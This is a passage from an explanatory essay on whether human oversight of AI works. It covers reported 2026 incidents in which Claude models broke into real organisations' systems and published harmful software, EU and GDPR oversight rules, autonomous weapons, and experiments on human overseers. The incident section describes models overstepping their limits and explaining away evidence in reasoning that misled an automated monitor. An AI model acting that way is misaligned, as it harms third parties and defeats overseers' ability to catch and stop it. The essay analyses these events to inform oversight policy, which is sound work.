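Several security tests that went wrong in 2026 bear on all three claims. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and no person took part.

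Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In its fuller assessment, it said the models had also reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. These are the company's judgements about its own models, and the research organisation METR is investigating independently.

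Unlike the Uber operator in Tempe, who had little time to react, someone who checked every two hours would have had several chances to end each run. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. A person on call could have ended that run. The off-switch game assumes that someone is there to respond when the machine waits, but nobody was there in these cases.

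Recognising the danger would have been harder. The person would probably have shared the false belief that the test was offline, and would have read pages of Mythos 5's reasoning repeating it. That reasoning misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 per cent. A human reviewer might also have done better by looking at where the model was connecting before reading its explanations.

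People also could not have watched everything. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs. One person reading them at ten minutes each would need 23,500 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work. The search used AI and still missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic says its new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour. Such monitors could watch every run and alert a person when something looks wrong.

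Telling the models what people wanted had mixed results. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Claude Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Telling a model what people want protects them only if the model gives those wishes enough weight against finishing its task.

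People could have helped most before the tests began, by properly isolating the test systems. Anthropic believes this would have prevented all of the incidents. But isolation is not always possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

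All these models were running without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic's tests had instructed them to attack a target, so the incidents are weak evidence about how often models misbehave in ordinary use. They are stronger evidence that someone with the formal power to stop a system can fail to do so because nobody has told them that something is wrong.

### When competition removes the person

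People may also lose control even if every machine obeys them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over these roles, that dependence weakens. Organisations that keep people involved in decisions become slower and more expensive than rivals that don't, so people gradually lose influence. An off switch might still exist, but using it could shut down services that everyone relies on.

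Competition can lead companies to remove people from a system even when those people make it safer. Suppose a lawyer's review adds £40 to the cost of a lease and prevents an average of £100 of harm, £90 to tenants and £10 to the letting agency. The review has a net benefit of £60 overall, but the agency loses £30 on it. An agency that drops the review can therefore undercut competitors that keep it.

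There is already evidence of competitive pressure to remove people from oversight, but less evidence that removing them causes harm. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as output grew, and quality did not drop suddenly. Some of the people removed because of competition may have been adding very little safety.

One reply is that the law can change the agency's calculation. If the agency had to compensate tenants for the full £100 of harm, it would save £60 on each lease by keeping the lawyer. A rule that applies to every competitor also removes the advantage of cutting corners. Large airliners still carry two pilots because regulators require them, although an airline could save money with one. Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies to this reply too, because such rules depend on governments that still answer to people.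 Countries that compete with one another may also be slower to adopt them.

Another reply is that people can delegate to AI without giving up control. Airline passengers, for example, are safer because they don't fly the plane themselves. People could own the machines, vote on how governments use them, and have AI advisers that warn them when they are losing influence. But ownership may be concentrated, as Brynjolfsson fears, and an adviser that knows much more than its user raises the problem that Garber and colleagues describe.

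The argument is convincing about incentives but much less so about the outcome. Nobody has measured how much a government's responsiveness to its citizens depends on needing their work, and laws have kept people in some jobs for decades despite the cost. Still, the argument shows why a working off switch on each machine would not be enough to keep people in control of a society.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

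In November 2026, the heads of several AI companies publicly argued about how much control people should give up. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, imagined offering people a cure for cancer in return for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future". He called this "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

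The news site Axios then reported that many people at Anthropic think superintelligent AI should make some of humanity's decisions, and that leaders of rival companies objected. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei calls it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. In the post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compares government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have always promised faster and better decisions. Even if they were right, he says, people should not trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguishes handing government to AI from letting it do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a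 cancer drug. He also complains that some AI executives say AI should be "just a tool" but do nothing different in their own products.

His critics can point to a February interview with the *New York Times*, in which he said that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and to his prediction in late 2024 that AI systems would become leaders and give people orders. The February remark is compatible with his distinction if he meant tasks like driving, where Waymo's record supports him. The 2024 remark was a prediction, not a recommendation. Elon Musk, who has long predicted that superintelligent AI would leave people "like pet Labradors", reposted Amodei's statement with the word "Interesting."

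Altman, Wang and Amodei all reject a handover of society, so they disagree less about the principle than the argument suggests. They also run competing companies, and Anthropic had gone public only a week before Amodei's post. It is harder to tell whether Amodei's distinction between tasks and government will hold. A council could let AI draft its planning rules, then summarise objections and recommend decisions. Each step is a task, but councillors might keep the final vote and no longer understand what they are voting on. Kulveit and colleagues describe this gradual loss of control, which can happen even if nobody favours it.

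The same difficulty arises inside the AI companies. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September, and that each new version speeds up work on the next. Amodei says "we may want limits" on AI that builds its own successors, but has not said where those limits should be. He says he does not expect that Claude could safely build a series of leading models entirely by itself.

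## Do rules that require human oversight work?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess whether someone should get credit, or act as safety parts in lifts. An AI that drafts the baker's lease would probably not count as high-risk, but the one her bank uses to decide whether to lend her money for the second shop would, if she borrows in her own name.

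Most of the article addresses the provider, the company that makes the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, in this case the bank. The table paraphrases the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reflects the law as of 27 July 2026.

| Paragraph | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. |
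| 2 | Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the Act's other requirements. It must allow for foreseeable misuse. |
| 3 | The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider builds them in, tells the deployer what to put in place, or does both. |
| 4(a) | Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to spot when it malfunctions. |
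| 4(b) | They must be able to stay aware of automation bias. |
| 4(c) | They must be able to interpret the output correctly. |
| 4(d) | They must be able to ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system. |
| 4(e) | They must be able to intervene, or to stop the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar. |
| 5 | If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law may exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers this disproportionate. |

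A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 does not specify how many mistakes an overseer has to catch for the oversight to be "effective". A loan officer who has read a warning about automation bias may still accept an incorrect score.

Automation bias would also be hard to prove. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that proving it requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. The provider can state how accurate the system should be, but oversight also has to protect fundamental rights, and a bank and its supplier may reasonably disagree about what fair lending is. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable form of proof.

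No one has had to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim was to give companies the technical standards before the duties begin. Evidence about whether such rules work therefore has to come from older policies and from experiments.

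Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), one of the older rules, has applied since 2018. It gives a right to the person affected rather than imposing a design duty on the manufacturer. People have the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as the refusal of a loan can. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

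The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a bank could have an officer click "confirm" on every refusal and claim that a person decided. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

### What "human control" of a weapon means

Governments have found it even harder to agree on oversight of weapons. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross describes autonomous weapons as ones that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on them by 2028. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports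 that states made no commitment to binding rules, although the UN secretary-general and many countries wanted them.

A group of government experts adopted a report by consensus in September, after three years of work. It refers to "control and human judgment", a phrase that states interpret differently. If a commander sends a drone to destroy armoured vehicles, a strict reading requires a person to confirm each target before the drone fires. On a looser reading, the commander has exercised control by restricting the drone to one valley for one hour, and the drone can pick its own targets within those limits.

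Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the expert talks asked whether control could be indirect. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey answered that it understood the phrase neither to create a new legal standard nor to require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

Under the looser reading, people exercise control before the event, as with an airbag. This is more convincing for open sea than for a valley where a school bus may arrive forty minutes later. The experts' August draft addressed part of this problem by prohibiting the use of these weapons where their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require (ICRC, 2026).

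Some arguments for human control of weapons do not depend on how accurate the weapons are. In Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026), the ICRC's legal adviser Georgia Hinds says better technology cannot make it acceptable for an algorithm to decide who dies. She also says the commander has to remain responsible, because "you cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law."

### Green's two objections

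Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks rules that require human oversight usually fail. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. His first objection is that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. They accept bad advice, reject good advice, and often cannot tell one from the other. He adds in Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025) that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

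His other objection is that a human overseer makes a flawed system look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter on video. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work. He also said the software, used by itself, would misidentify people about 96 per cent of the time. The city could defend using such a tool only because detectives were supposed to check its matches.

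Courts have reasoned in a similar way. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial score that predicts reoffending, although the defendant could not see how the company calculated it. The court required a written warning about the score's limits and trusted judges to weigh it against everything else they knew.

The objection about legitimacy depends partly on the one about ability. If detectives caught nearly every false match, their presence would be a good reason to accept the software. So the main question is how well overseers perform, which may vary by job.

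### Can overseers prevent discrimination?

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's own research service, ran one of the most relevant tests. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose between the two applicants in each pair.

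The applicants were real people. The "job" applicants had earlier added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The "loan" applicants had received money that tripled in value, and then decided how much to return. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had added quickly or repaid generously.

About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

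Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women, but their nationality bias did not shrink. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, so the warning and the final say did not stop them from passing on the generic AI's discrimination.

The professionals did not follow the AI blindly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals' own preferences for a gender or nationality affected their choices about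 as much with AI as without it.

The low rate of agreement suggests that the generic AI would have discriminated more if it had decided alone. People probably reduced the effect of its bias, but only by ignoring much of its advice, good and bad, and they added biases of their own. These professionals would have scored well under a rule that measures oversight by how often people override the machine.

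The experiment is a harsh test of Article 14 in some respects. Nobody gave the professionals the job of preventing discrimination, trained them for it or told them when to override a grade, and they were paid for picking good performers. The 13 who took part in follow-up interviews and workshops asked for that guidance. But they saw themselves as representing their employer, and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines even when they disagreed about what was fair. Training would not change this if the bank prefers the result the AI recommends.

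Oversight has worked better in some real offices. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect use a computer-generated risk score, and a technical fault made some scores wrong for a time. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, so they had evidence apart from the score. The professionals in the European experiment saw only the characteristics the AI had graded.

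### Looking beyond the single overseer

The Allegheny staff also worked with callers, supervisors and each other. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships like these than on one operator's relationship with a machine. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that experts in fields such as radiology, policing and law develop and use their expertise by dealing with other people.

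Banks discusses relationships among the professionals who use an AI, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect. At the baker's bank, a loan officer unsure about seasonal income might ask a colleague who has lent to bakeries, but she may not if an AI gives her a confident score. Banks adds that sycophantic chatbots could make professionals less willing to hear criticism from colleagues. Developers would learn more by watching loan officers at work than by interviewing one.

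This account explains why a well-designed screen may not be enough, as the university tutors who oversaw a learning assistant also found. But Banks does not report a test of this theory. A bank could test it by requiring a randomly chosen group of officers to discuss doubtful cases with a colleague, then comparing how many planted errors they and the other officers catch.

Discussion can also lead colleagues to talk each other into the same mistake. Article 14's rule on remote identification protects against this by requiring two people to confirm a match separately. In Anthropic's coding experiment, testers caught only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. If two checkers each caught that share of mistakes, they would together catch about 25 per cent if they were fully independent, but still only 13.6 per cent if they always missed the same ones.

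### The case for keeping the mandates

Defenders of these rules can accept much of this evidence, because catching mistakes is only one purpose of oversight. *Better together* discusses European court rulings that link fairness to human intervention, and treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. In one of those cases, about airline passenger data, the court required a person to review each automated match. If the police stop a passenger because of a match, someone must then be able to justify it.

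A loan officer who must process 200 applications a day cannot justify each decision, and naming her as the overseer protects the bank more than the applicants.

The right to contest a decision is a stronger defence, because it involves somebody with a reason to look for the mistake. Suppose a bank's system refuses 1,000 loans and 50 of the refusals are wrong. If half of the people wrongly refused appeal, and 5 per cent of the others do, the bank receives about 73 appeals, of which 25 are justified. An officer who reviewed 73 refusals at random would find, on average, fewer than four wrong ones. Appeals therefore give reviewers cases that are more likely to contain mistakes, often with new evidence, such as a baker's signed contracts for next summer's weddings.

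Appeals can't correct mistakes that nobody notices or complains about. A woman whom the generic AI graded down would see only her own rejection, and might not know that a similar man had been accepted. Someone would have to compare many decisions to find that pattern.

Mandates can also change what companies build. A provider that has to make its output interpretable and include a working stop function must think about the overseer before it sells the product. This could help even where individual overseers do poorly, since an organisation can use the logs and controls to investigate complaints or halt a faulty system. But providers may comply as cheaply as possible, by adding only a warning and a button. The technical standards will largely determine whether they do more than that.

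Article 14 also partly answers Green, because it directs oversight particularly at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, which include data quality and accuracy. On that reading, human oversight is the last safeguard and cannot excuse a system that fails the earlier ones. We will not know whether regulators will enforce it that way until the duties apply.

### Rules that companies write for their models

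A legally required stop button is of limited use if an agent works around it. Some companies are therefore writing rules for the models themselves. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) set out the approach of Microsoft AI, which he leads. He wants very capable AI that remains "subordinate" and "controllable", tends to specialise in one field, and has limited autonomy. He admits that nobody has given him a reassuring answer about how to contain systems that keep improving, and that less safe systems may develop faster.

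In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than get round a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to have a revised version guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet about its effect.

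Stating a principle is probably not enough. Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, yet the company's models broke into real systems during the 2026 security tests.

To find out whether its code works, Microsoft could train two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one learns the code, and then give both 1,000 tasks that they can finish only by breaking a rule. For example, a lease agent might be able to submit a signed lease only by using a lawyer's password left in a shared folder. If the ordinary copy broke the rules in 200 tasks and the other in 20, the code would have reduced violations by 90%. At that 2% rate, though, an agent that met 50,000 such situations a month would still break the rules 1,000 times.

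The copies should also get tasks that they can finish within the rules, because a model that gave up on every task would never break a rule. Testers should interrupt some tasks halfway to see whether the model stops. The tests should be hard to recognise, since a model might behave better when it detects one. Outsiders should be able to repeat the tests, because Microsoft can rewrite its code at any time and has an interest in a good result.

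Even if an AI system obeyed every human order, people might not know when to give one. Suleyman reports that a Microsoft system solved 85 per cent of a set of very difficult medical cases, while doctors solved about 20 per cent at most. A doctor could switch off such a system at any time and still have little idea which of its diagnoses to reject.

### Proving that oversight works before relying on it

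Green proposes moving the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports its planned form of oversight. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve it. Testing would proceed in stages, so that the agency learns how people work with the algorithm before anyone's benefits or liberty depend on it.

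Applying the same approach to the baker's bank would mean comparing loan officers alone, the AI alone, and officers with the AI, all under the officers' normal caseload and deadlines. This would measure both augmentation and synergy.

The bank cannot get all the right answers from past loans, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could instead plant known errors, such as an income of £32,000 entered as £3,200. To look for discrimination, it could use pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender or nationality, and give each half of a pair to a different officer. People outside the lending team should decide beforehand what counts as fair and how many errors are acceptable.

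Suppose the AI alone mishandles 10 per cent of the test files, and the bank hopes officers will reduce this to 7 per cent. The bank would need about 1,350 files in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. At ten minutes a file, that is 225 hours of officers' time for each group that includes them. A large bank could easily spare this time, but a small council might have to share its tests with other councils that use the same system.

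The bank would have to repeat the test whenever the provider updated the AI or the officers' caseload doubled. Utah's acne pilot is based on a similar idea, but it reduces physicians' review after set numbers of patients, whereas Green's approach would make that change depend on what the reviews had found.

If the officers failed, the bank could give them more time, send them only the appeals, or drop the system. It could also conclude that the AI does better alone and openly defend using it without them. Under Green's approach, it could not keep the system and cite the officers as the safeguard.
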